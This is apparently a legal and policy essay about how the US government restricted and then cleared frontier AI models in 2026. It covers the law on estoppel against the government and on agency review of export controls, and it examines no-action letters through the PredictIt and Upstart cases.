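This letter came close to being a usable decision because it named a model, a group of users and a finding, but it was much less clear about the grounds. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. The letter also left Fable 5 blocked. A day later, some agencies had concluded that Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*. Lutnick signed the letters, but he was evidently waiting for other agencies before releasing the public model.

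On June 30 he withdrew the controls after his department evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the technology would reach people who should not have it. According to the letter, which Reuters saw and Sobhan (2026) describes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

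Anthropic published its own list of four commitments the same day. It would give officials early access to models that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, notify them of significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a shared industry standard. The two lists only partly overlap. For example, a third party could not tell from the published wording whether early access falls under cooperation on "protocols" or is a separate promise that Anthropic could break without risking new controls.

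Fable 5 became available again on July 1. Mythos 5 returned more slowly, although neither model now needed a licence. Anthropic had restored access for a set of US organisations that the government approved on June 26, and was still coordinating with officials about its other partners, including those abroad. Officials apparently still had a say in which customers could use Mythos 5 after the legal restriction ended.

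### GPT-5.6 and the permission nobody granted

OpenAI avoided a shutdown by accepting a slower launch. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June. OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Then two White House offices asked it to begin with a small set of government-approved partners. Altman spoke to Lutnick on June 24. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

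The preview opened on June 26 to around 20 companies. Axios reported that the government had approved them, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". A company can share a list without asking permission to use it, so OpenAI's wording gives more prominence to its own role in the choice. OpenAI presented the limits as a response to a request, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's situation. It also said that the government had "expressed support" for a broad launch soon if further testing raised no concerns.

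CAISI did that testing while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted," and added that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a back and forth with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

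The White House statement was consistent with the June 2 order but less consistent with what Kessler told Congress later that month. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. A developer that heard both statements would sensibly act as if it needed permission. But if the government granted OpenAI nothing, the company has no commitment it can hold the government to. Anthropic had a far worse month, but it at least had a letter lifting the controls.

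It is also hard to tell whether officials applied the same standard to both companies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models "High" for cyber capability, below the company's top level, "Critical", because the two strongest could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. According to the security vendor Penligent, the card also reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

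If that summary is accurate, the government shut down one model over a bypass that its developer considered minor, but did not block another in which testers had repeatedly found the most serious kind of bypass. There may be good reasons for the difference. OpenAI fixed the reported vulnerabilities before the public launch and agreed to the staged release. Its model might also have been less dangerous, although a source told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 was "Mythos-like".

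### What one page could have settled on June 9

On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the shutdown. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked who had prepared the technical evaluations, when officials first raised concerns with Anthropic, whether other public models had the same capability, and who could restore access. They were trying to reconstruct a decision after the event. A one-page record that officials and Anthropic had both signed on launch day would not have stopped Amazon from finding its bypass, or made the two sides agree on how serious it was. But it could have answered these questions:

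- Which version of Fable 5, with which safeguards, had American officials tested, and when?
- Which agencies had taken part, and what was the NSA's position?
- What had the testers found, and had they seen UK AISI's results?
- Had someone with authority decided not to object, or had officials only received notice of the date?
- What did being the order's "first test case" require Anthropic to do?
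- Which kinds of jailbreak would call for a repair, and which for taking the model offline?
- Whom would each side contact about a newly discovered jailbreak, and how long would Anthropic have to respond?

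## What the law gives a company that relied on an informal yes

Suppose an official had told Anthropic on June 8, 2026, the day before it released Claude Fable 5, that the government had no objection. Under American law, Anthropic almost certainly could not have held the government to that statement when the Commerce Department restricted the model four days later. Courts give more protection to people whom officials have misled about what is a crime, and to people who hold a formal written decision. But Congress has exempted the export-control powers that Commerce used in June from most of the ordinary rules on court review.

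### Why an official's assurance does not bind the government

If one private party reasonably relies on another's misleading statement and ends up worse off, a court may stop the other party from contradicting that statement. Lawyers call this estoppel. The Supreme Court has refused to apply it to the federal government on the same terms.

In 1945 some Idaho farmers applied to a federal corporation for crop insurance. They told its local agents that they were planting 460 acres of spring wheat, 400 of them on land already sown with winter wheat. The agents said the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it, and the corporation refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded wheat. In *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the corporation, though it accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the agents and could have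 recovered from a private insurer. The majority held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent is exceeding his authority, even if the agent doesn't know it. The corporation had published the regulations in the Federal Register, which counted as notice to everyone. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect farmers to read the Register.

*Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984) concerned a nonprofit that cared for patients at home and had hired staff with a federal jobs grant. It asked Travelers Insurance, which handled its Medicare payments for the government, whether it could also charge Medicare for their salaries. A Travelers manager said yes, and Travelers repeated the advice several times, always orally. The advice was wrong, and Travelers demanded $71,480 back. The Supreme Court ruled against the nonprofit partly because it had lost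 only money it should never have received. The nonprofit also knew that Travelers could not settle policy questions, but had not asked the health department. Another reason was that the advice was oral. The Court reasoned that officials think harder about advice they have to write down, and that others can then check it.

Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, did get advice in writing. In 1986 he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn as a school-bus driver without losing the pension. A specialist told him the old rule and gave him an outdated official form that confirmed it. Richmond earned too much under the new rule and lost $3,993 in pension payments. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only as Congress has authorised. Otherwise,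 the Court reasoned, officials could change the law by giving wrong advice about it. The majority also feared that the government would give less advice if it had to honour its employees' mistakes. It pointed out that Congress could protect people who relied on bad advice, and had done so in laws on securities, lending and wages.

The Supreme Court has never completely ruled out estoppel against the government, but *209. Estoppel*, an archived Justice Department manual, notes that no decision of the Court has applied it. Anthropic would have had one advantage over Richmond, because it would not have been asking for public money. In a separate opinion in Richmond's case, Justice White distinguished between asking a court to restrain a discretionary power and asking it to make officials break a statute. Anthropic would have been making the first, milder request, because no known law obliged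 Commerce Secretary Lutnick to restrict Fable 5.

The rest of Anthropic's case would have been weak. The published accounts mention notices and joint tests, but no promise. Even if a CAISI researcher had made one, Anthropic would have been relying on an office with no power over exports, much as the nonprofit relied on Travelers. It also could not easily have recovered its losses, because the statute that lets people sue the government for its employees' wrongful acts excludes claims of misrepresentation.

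### When bad advice is a defence

Relying on an official's mistake is a stronger defense when the government tries to punish someone. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission investigating subversive activities led witnesses to believe they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. In fact, an Ohio statute removed that right by giving witnesses immunity, and the state prosecuted them for refusing. The Supreme Court overturned convictions in the case because due process does not allow a state to punish people for doing what its own officials said they could do.

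The Court applied the same idea to a company in 1973. Federal prosecutors had charged the Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation with discharging waste into a river without a permit. The company argued that the Army Corps of Engineers' regulations had led it to believe the law covered only waste that obstructed shipping, and the Court held that it was entitled to present evidence of this. In *Richmond*, the Court acknowledged that the justices had since disagreed about whether this was a case of estoppel.

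A related rule, fair notice, bars an agency from penalising conduct unless it has given people a reasonable chance to know the conduct was forbidden. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's findings against two broadcasters over brief swearing and nudity because the commission had announced its stricter policy only after the programmes aired.

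If Commerce had tried to fine Anthropic for serving foreign users between June 9 and June 12, these rules would have given the company an excellent defence, since no public rule had required a licence for that. But these rules would not have kept Fable 5 online, because Lutnick's letter gave explicit notice of what Anthropic could no longer do.

### An answer that a court will review

A company can also challenge an agency's decision directly. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, allows lawsuits over "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a decision is normally final if it meets two conditions. The agency must have finished deciding, and the result must settle someone's rights or obligations or have other legal consequences. A tester's comments to a developer would usually fail at least the second condition.

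The Court applied this test to a wetland in Minnesota in *U.S. Army Corps of Eng'rs v. Hawkes Co.* (2016). Three companies wanted to mine peat on a 530-acre site. The Clean Water Act forbids anyone to discharge pollutants into "the waters of the United States" without a permit, and some wetlands count as such waters. The Corps issued landowners two kinds of "jurisdictional determination". In a preliminary one, it said only that there might be protected waters on the land, while in an approved one it gave a definite answer. The Corps gave the companies an approved determination that the Act covered their site because of the site's connection to a river some 120 miles away.

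When they sued, the Corps replied that they had two other options. They could start work without a permit and defend themselves if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took action, risking penalties of up to $37,500 a day. Or they could apply for a permit and challenge a refusal. One study had found that the average applicant for such a permit spent 788 days and $271,596 on the process.

All eight justices agreed that the companies could sue at once. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a finding of no protected waters would have bound both the Corps and the EPA for five years, and neither could have brought a civil case against the companies. Private citizens could still have sued, but not for penalties over discharges that had already ended. The Corps' finding that there were protected waters denied the companies this safe harbour, so it had legal consequences too.

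| | Approved determination | Preliminary determination | Fable 5 before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Protected waters are present or absent | They may be present | None published |
| Who is bound | The Corps and the EPA, for five years | Nobody | Nobody, on the public record |
| Appeal within the agency | Yes | No | None known |
| Status in the agency's rules | Final agency action | Advice | None |

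The Corps could revise an approved determination if it received new information, but Roberts did not think this made the decision less final, because agencies can usually reconsider. An agency that tested AI models could therefore keep the right to reopen its conclusions and still issue something a court would treat as a decision.

The EPA's commitment was less secure. It came from a memorandum of agreement between the two agencies, and the government's lawyers argued that the memorandum did not cover ordinary determinations and that the EPA could change or revoke it at will. Justice Kagan considered the memorandum central to the case, while Justice Ginsburg would have reached the same result without it. Justice Kennedy warned that if the government was right, owners would get much less protection than the ruling suggested. A favourable finding from CAISI would protect a developer even less,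 because no public agreement commits the National Security Agency or Commerce's export-control bureau to respect it.

### The legal basis of the June 12 letter

Lutnick's letter would have passed the *Bennett* test easily, because it imposed an immediate licence requirement on a named company. It is much less certain that he had the power to send it.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets its Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared military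 intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern could get the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

This kind of notice, known as an "is informed" letter, takes effect without public consultation. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but it had never used one so broadly.

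The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export. A user of Fable 5 sends text and gets text back, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce's rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreign national, and in 2016 the bureau explained that potential access alone is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best counterargument, that a rival could train its own model on Fable's answers. But the rules allow companies to give compiled software to foreign nationals in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original code from it. The essay adds that the regulation concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied to foreigners everywhere.

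Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found Commerce's authority at least plausible on its face. A model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. That theory supports a ban on particular answers better than a ban on all foreign access, and he thought Commerce would have to justify the wider ban by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. He noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that Commerce did not already have that power, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

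Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, Anthropic may have shut off its customers without being legally required to, but few companies would risk prosecution to test that reading.

Commerce could impose the restriction alone, as Kessler, the bureau's head, told Congress. But the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, S&P Global reported, so they would normally have had a say in any licence that relaxed it. Kessler may be right about the regulation, but there may still be a problem under the statute. The four House members had asked Lutnick in June whether he followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies,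 according to the letter from Rep. Liccardo's office.

### The claims that remained

A company would normally take these arguments to court under the APA. But a section of the U.S. Code titled *Administrative procedure* exempts Commerce's functions under the 2018 Act from the APA's rules on public comment, hearings and judicial review. A 1979 export law also shielded Commerce from judicial review, according to the National Academies.

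The exemption takes away more than the right to sue over a final decision. Under the APA, a court can set aside a change of policy if the agency ignored people who had relied on the old one. The Supreme Court did this in 2020, when it blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to end protection from deportation for people brought to the country as children. This may be the best legal protection for those who relied on something less than a formal promise, but Anthropic could not have used it. The exemption also covers the APA's provision on declaratory orders, so Commerce could not have used that procedure to give Anthropic a binding answer on export controls.

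Anthropic could still have argued that Lutnick had no power to act as he did. Courts hear such claims even when the APA doesn't apply, but the challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its authority. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese company challenged Commerce's decision to put it on an export blacklist. The same exemption from the APA applied, so the company had to meet this standard, and an appeals court found that it was unlikely to succeed. Anthropic's case looks stronger, since it could have disputed that there was any export to control. But even a court that found Commerce's reading of the rules strained might not have called it a plain violation.

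Constitutional claims would have survived too, because courts do not assume that Congress meant to block them unless it clearly says so. Anthropic could have argued that the order restricted speech, that the company had no fair chance to respond, or that officials were punishing it for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. In that dispute, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had violated the company's constitutional rights by blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) called the government's record "slim". But a month later, a different court upheld a parallel designation under another law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Retaliation would also have been harder to prove over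 Fable 5, because Amazon's report of a bypass gave officials a separate reason to act.

Anthropic's remaining option was to disobey by leaving Fable 5 online, then argue at a penalty hearing that access was not an export. Commerce's exemption does not cover civil penalties, which it can impose only after a hearing. But anyone who wilfully breaks the export rules can face up to 20 years in prison. In *Hawkes* the Court refused to make the peat companies risk serious penalties before they could get a ruling, but it was applying the law from which Congress had exempted Commerce.

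Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in Washington on June 23, The Next Web reported. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. The models had been offline for 18 days, which is a long time for a business that depends on them, but lawsuits usually take much longer. In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane noted that the withdrawal letter sets no criteria for bringing the controls back. The letter also does not guarantee Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal.

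### What Commerce already puts in writing

Anthropic could have asked the bureau for a written answer before the launch. Under 15 CFR 748.3, companies can make two kinds of request. A classification identifies the entry on the government's control list, if any, that covers a product. An advisory opinion addresses a planned transaction, including whether it needs a licence and whether the bureau would be likely to grant one.

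If the bureau had told Anthropic in writing that foreign users could use Fable 5 without a licence, the company would have been in a much better position than the nonprofit in *Heckler*, because it would have had a document from the office responsible for the question. But the document would have covered only export law, not whether the safeguards were adequate.

It might not have lasted, either. A classification describes a product rather than the people who might obtain it, and the regulation Lutnick cited lets Commerce require a licence for any item subject to its export rules, whatever its classification. An opinion that a licence is likely does not oblige the bureau to grant one.

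The bureau had even taken a published position on remote access, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software in the cloud is not an export if the provider does not transfer the technology or source code. Mayer Brown noted that companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026. The opinions were not promises to Anthropic, and the bureau was not considering models that could write working cyberattacks when it issued them. But they were long-standing written advice from the responsible office, and Commerce still took the opposite view without warning when Lutnick's letter treated access to Fable 5 as an export.

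Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could instead identify the technical features that worry it and add them to the control list, which has a holding category for new technologies. Developers could then check a model against the list before launch.

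## No-action letters: securities staff, PredictIt and Upstart

Commerce's advisory opinions tell companies how the export rules apply, but a no-action letter can leave the law unsettled because agency staff promise only not to recommend enforcement. American financial regulators have written such letters for decades. The letters are fairly quick and cheap, but a company that builds a business on one is at risk if the staff change their minds. In 2022, staff withdrew the letter that PredictIt, an election-betting site, had relied on.

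### A request to the SEC

Suppose a shareholder wants to sell stock without registering the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. She thinks an exemption covers her but doesn't want to find out in court whether she is right. She writes to the SEC's staff, explaining how she got the shares, how she plans to sell them and why she believes the sale is legal. At the top of the letter, she lists each section of the statute and each rule involved.

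The staff don't have to answer. When they do, most of their letters describe the request, analyse the facts and discuss the law, according to the SEC's investor page *No-Action Letters*. Staff can state in one sentence that they would not recommend enforcement "based on the facts and representations" in the request. If the shareholder left out an awkward fact, or later sells in a different way, the letter does not cover the sale.

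The eCFR's *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications* then requires the SEC to make both letters public as soon as practicable. The person who asked can request up to 120 days of confidentiality, counted from the date of the reply. If staff refuse, she has 30 days to withdraw her letter, which they then keep in their files unanswered and unpublished. An AI developer could accept similar terms. Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, could ask privately about its model Heron and launch it, and the exchange could become public a few months later.

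The letter commits only the staff, who reserve the right to change their position. The SEC's commissioners can still vote to sue, and courts and private plaintiffs can disagree with the staff. SEC staff once told Walmart that they would not recommend action if it left a proposal about gun sales off its shareholder ballot. Trinity Wall Street, a New York church that owned Walmart shares, sued the company anyway and won in the trial court. Walmart won on appeal in 2015, but the appeals court described no-action letters as "only informal views of the staff". A letter still helps its recipient, because the staff who would normally build a case have said that they don't intend to.

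### Three letters that mean different things

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, defines its letters unusually clearly. Its rule, in the eCFR's *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters*, sorts them by whom they bind and who may rely on them.

| Type of letter | What it contains | Who is bound | Who may rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
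| Exemptive | Relief from a specific legal requirement | The Commission and its staff | Only the named beneficiary |
| No-action | A promise not to recommend enforcement | Only the division that issued it | Only the named beneficiary |
| Interpretative | Advice or guidance | Only the division that issued it | Other people as well |

An exemptive letter is a stronger promise and requires more authority. Staff can issue one only if the Commission has the power to grant the exemption and has delegated that power to them. Readers can tell which kind of letter they have from the label staff gave it, which the CFTC warns controls the letter's effect, whatever a publisher or law firm calls the letter.

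The rule is just as strict about requests. A company must describe something it plans to do, because staff won't answer hypothetical questions and will rarely excuse what has already happened. Someone who knows the facts must certify that they are true and complete. The company must also discuss legal authority that hurts its case, identify earlier letters on similar facts, and tell staff promptly about any material change, even after staff have replied. The reply is valid only if it is written, signed and sent in final form, and a failure to reply is not approval.

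Those last two provisions would have removed much of the confusion before the launch of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's supporters could not have read anything into the government's lack of objection, and officials would have had to write down what they expected of the company.

### PredictIt gets its letter

In 2014 New Zealand's Victoria University of Wellington wanted to run a small online market where Americans could trade on political events. Each contract would pay $1 if the event happened, so a price of 60 cents would suggest traders put the chance at about 60%. Academics would study the results. Such a market would normally have to register with the CFTC. On October 29, the CFTC's Division of Market Oversight promised in a letter not to recommend enforcement against the university for operating without registration.

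The Commission had banned a commercial exchange's election contracts two years before the letter, but staff explained in CFTC (2014) that the university's market would be non-profit and too small to pose the same threat to elections. They also noted that it resembled a University of Iowa market that had held a no-action letter since 1993.

Staff based their promise on the university's description of its plans. Each contract would have at most 5,000 traders, and each trader could invest at most $850 in it, which was Iowa's old $500 limit adjusted for inflation. Three professors and an administrator would run the market without pay, and fees would cover only basic costs. The political contracts would "include" bets on presidential elections, vice-presidential nominees and control of Congress. A for-profit company, Aristotle, would check traders' ages and identities, according to a footnote.

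The letter had no expiry date. Staff wrote that changed facts "may render this no-action relief void", but did not say how they would judge whether a change was serious enough or whether they would give the university a chance to fix it. They also kept the power to modify or end the relief at their discretion.

### Eight years of drift

By late November 2014 PredictIt had listed 33 contracts, and 14 did not concern elections. David Van Wagner, the division's chief counsel, emailed Aristotle's lawyer about a contract on the number of Ebola cases in the United States. He said the letter allowed "some flexibility" and called its examples "non-exclusive", but objected that Ebola seemed unrelated to elections "or any other meaningful political question". PredictIt closed the Ebola contract and kept others, including one on whether Iran would agree to a nuclear deal.

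The university's lawyers, Nightingale and Barker (2023), say in *Victoria University of Wellington response to CFTC Letter No. 23-03* that the email was the only written guidance on scope PredictIt received. They say that in 2020 a later director of the division introduced a narrower test, which required a contract to be closely related to the outcome of a particular election. In June 2022 her successor, Vincent McGonagle, who had signed the original letter, suggested that only US elections might qualify.

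PredictIt also grew, from about 15,000 funded accounts in 2015 to more than 43,000 in 2019. Aristotle's role expanded from identity checks to running the website, writing questions, settling contracts and handling disputes. Nightingale and Barker list meetings, emails and letters from 2017 onwards in which the operators told CFTC staff about Aristotle's work, often in answer to staff questions. The university also asked staff to amend the letter, but they did not.

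On August 4, 2022, McGonagle withdrew the letter. CFTC (2022) lists the original terms and explains the withdrawal in one sentence, stating that the university "has not operated its market in compliance" with them. It does not identify which terms the university broke. McGonagle told PredictIt to close all its remaining contracts by February 15, 2023, including any that had complied with the letter.

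Staff had given the university three reasons in a meeting that June, but they did not put their case in writing until March 2023, after Aristotle and others had sued. In CFTC (2023) they objected that Aristotle was operating the market in place of the professors and that a university subsidiary received $2,000 a month. They thought PredictIt's fees, 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, looked too high for a non-profit project. They also named 17 contracts outside the letter's scope, on subjects including Donald Trump's tweets, the Nobel Peace Prize and the possible extradition of a lion poacher.

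The university answered that the $2,000 covered only its overheads, that fees had come to less than 1.25% of the money traded, and that PredictIt had lost money over its lifetime. The 17 contracts were a tiny share of the 6,829 it had listed.

Staff had a good argument about Aristotle, because running the site and settling the contracts is a very different job from checking identities, and the 2014 letter was based on the professors' role. But the operators had disclosed the change, as the CFTC's rule required, and staff had let the market continue for years. Under the rule, silence does not approve a *request*, but the rule does not cover what silence means after a beneficiary reports a change. Each side could therefore interpret staff's silence in its own favor.

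The argument about scope was weaker, because Van Wagner's email had allowed for political contracts other than elections, so a contract on the Iran deal was probably allowed. The contract on the lion poacher is harder to defend, and the university conceded that reasonable people might disagree about some of the 17. Still, a clear written answer about scope in 2015 would have cost everyone much less than the lawsuit.

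### *Clarke v. CFTC*

Aristotle, several traders and some academics sued in Texas in September 2022. The university did not join the case. As the February deadline approached, the trial court had not ruled on the plaintiffs' request to keep the market open, so they went to the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit. That court blocked the shutdown in January 2023 and ruled for the plaintiffs in July by two votes to one.

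In *Clarke v. CFTC* (2023), the CFTC argued that its letter was only staff advice and that PredictIt was "free to continue unabated" with or without it, although the same staff had ordered the market to wind up. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan, writing for the majority, held that the letter counted as a licence because the university had sought permission to operate and the letter had given it. He also found that the withdrawal was final agency action, which a court could review. He pointed to the CFTC's own rule, which says that a beneficiary "may rely" on a no-action letter.

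The merits were easy to decide. A federal agency has to give reasons for its decisions, and a withdrawal that did not name a single broken term was "the epitome of arbitrary and capricious action". The judge refused to let the agency justify the withdrawal with the longer letter of March 2023, which staff wrote after the court had heard argument. He added that even that letter had not given the university the chance to correct problems that the law requires before an agency revokes a licence.

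Judge James Graves dissented, stressing that under the CFTC's rule a no-action letter binds only the division that issued it and leaves the Commission free to act. His reading of the rule is hard to fault. Duncan inferred that the words "may rely" had taken away some of the CFTC's discretion to enforce, but this fits poorly with the sentence that says the Commission is not bound. Judge James Ho, whose vote gave Duncan a majority, admitted that he knew of no other appeals court that had treated a no-action letter or its withdrawal as final agency action, and that some had held the opposite. He thought the question close enough to keep PredictIt open while the case continued.

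Even where *Clarke* applies, it mainly protects a company against an unexplained withdrawal. Staff might still be able to end a letter if they gave notice, explained their reasons and considered milder steps. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* adds that the full Commission could presumably have made a new decision without the court dismissing its reasons as after-the-fact justification. The ruling would not have helped Anthropic much in June 2026, because Congress exempted Commerce's export controls from this kind of review.

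The trial court then sent the case to Washington, where it spent months before a judge returned it to Texas in May 2024, according to Law360's *Clarke et al v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*. By 2025 the CFTC had new leaders who were friendlier to prediction markets, and the two sides resolved the case.

The first step was an amended letter, which the CFTC issued on July 14, 2025. The CFTC allowed the university to transfer the market to a US non-profit whose board of academics would choose the contracts, and explicitly allowed the non-profit to hire Aristotle for daily operations. It removed the cap on traders and tied the investment limit to the legal maximum for campaign donations, then $3,500. It also confirmed that the market could cover significant political questions as well as elections, but not war, terrorism or assassination. Staff gave more examples of permitted questions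 than before, such as court decisions, new regulations and the departure of officials, but the list was still not exhaustive.

Eight days later the Texas court entered final judgment. According to PredictIt (2025), the judgment declared the earlier withdrawal efforts invalid and barred the CFTC from trying to close the market over its current structure and features. If so, after almost three years PredictIt gained a protection that no staff letter could have given it, because a court order binds the whole agency.

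### Upstart changes its model

Upstart's letters involved a problem closer to the one AI developers face, because its product kept changing. Upstart runs a lending platform that uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan and at what price. Its model considers information that traditional credit scores leave out, such as education and work history. This created a legal risk, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics, and a model can disadvantage a protected group without using those characteristics directly. Upstart said it was unclear how much testing a lender had to do to rule this out.

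In September 2017 Upstart received the first no-action letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bureau's staff wrote that they had "no present intent" to recommend action over the model under the Act, according to Upstart's (2020) application for a second letter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFPB's First No-Action Letter* (2017) noted that this was only the staff's current assessment, not the bureau's official policy. LexBlog added that the letter did not bind other agencies or private plaintiffs. In return, Upstart sent the bureau regular data on its lending and had to notify it before adding new variables to the model.

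The second letter, dated November 30, 2020, was stronger. In it, the bureau itself promised not to bring supervisory or enforcement actions against Upstart for alleged discrimination through the model, according to Orrick's *CFPB issues automated underwriting NAL to Fintech* (2020). The letter was to last 36 months. Upstart had to periodically test the model's effects on different groups and its accuracy for each, and look for less discriminatory alternatives, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter to Lending Platform's AI-Driven Underwriting Model*. It also had to tell the bureau about significant changes before making them.

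On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add a large number of new variables to its model. The CFPB replied that it needed enough time to evaluate them. Upstart expected to make more urgent revisions because credit markets were volatile, so it asked the bureau to let the letter expire immediately. The bureau treated this as a request to terminate the letter and issued the order on June 8, about 17 months early. Upstart lost only the promise in the letter. It could keep lending, and it could now change the model without waiting for the bureau to evaluate the changes.

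Both sides had sensible positions. A lender that can't update its model during a market upheaval may misprice thousands of loans. The bureau could not keep promising to leave a model alone after the company had replaced much of what the bureau's staff had examined. It also worried that people might mistake the letter for an endorsement, and concluded that keeping the letter in force responsibly would take closer monitoring, more time and more staff, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022).

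Slow review may not have been Upstart's only reason. A month earlier the bureau had announced that it was playing down its no-action letters, which it said had "proved to be ineffective", Banking Dive reported. Upstart cited the bureau's changing priorities as well as the need to keep its model accurate, according to *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request* (Manas, 2022). A no-action letter is worth less when the agency has lost interest in issuing them, and Upstart may have thought its letter no longer justified the paperwork.

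Payactiv, which lets workers draw wages before payday, made a similar choice the same month. It held a CFPB approval order for its existing products and wanted to change its fees. JD Supra reports that Payactiv asked the bureau to end the order, although it could have applied to modify it. But the bureau had already told Payactiv that it was considering ending the order because the company had wrongly suggested that the CFPB endorsed its products.

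If an agency had given Larkfield a letter about Heron on Upstart's terms, Larkfield would face the same choice with every significant update. AI developers update their models often. The agency could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance which changes need no new review, as US regulators do for some medical devices.

### Are staff letters a good way to make decisions?

Critics have long complained that staff make law through these letters without the public consultation that a formal rule requires. In 1970 the advisory body ACUS recommended that the SEC turn the policies behind its no-action letters into rules wherever it could, and elsewhere publish illustrative cases and explain how it had decided them. The PredictIt affair supports the complaint, because over eight years officials applied at least two tests for deciding which political contracts were allowed, suggested a third, and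 never amended the letter to match.

Letters can also treat competitors unequally. A CFTC no-action letter protects only its beneficiary, so a rival with an identical product has to apply for its own or comply with the full rules. The rival also cannot easily challenge the letter in court. In 1989, a federal appeals court dismissed the Chicago Board of Trade's challenge to an SEC staff letter that helped a competing trading system. SEC staff sometimes reduce the problem by letting others rely on a letter if their facts are substantially similar.

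Applying for a letter doesn't take much work, at least for a firm that already has good lawyers. The CFTC expects about 44 requesters a year to spend around 40 hours each, according to PolicyRisk's *CFTC Extends Collection on Interpretative and Exemption Letter Requests*. Letters can also be much faster than formal approval. Victoria University got its letter within about four months of asking. Bloomberg Government's *PredictIt Gains CFTC Approval to Launch Regulated Exchange* (2025) reported that Aristotle applied to the CFTC for full exchange and clearinghouse licences in late 2021 and received them only in September 2025. This comparison somewhat overstates how much faster letters are, because Aristotle was suing the agency for most of that time and a licence allows much more than a small academic market.

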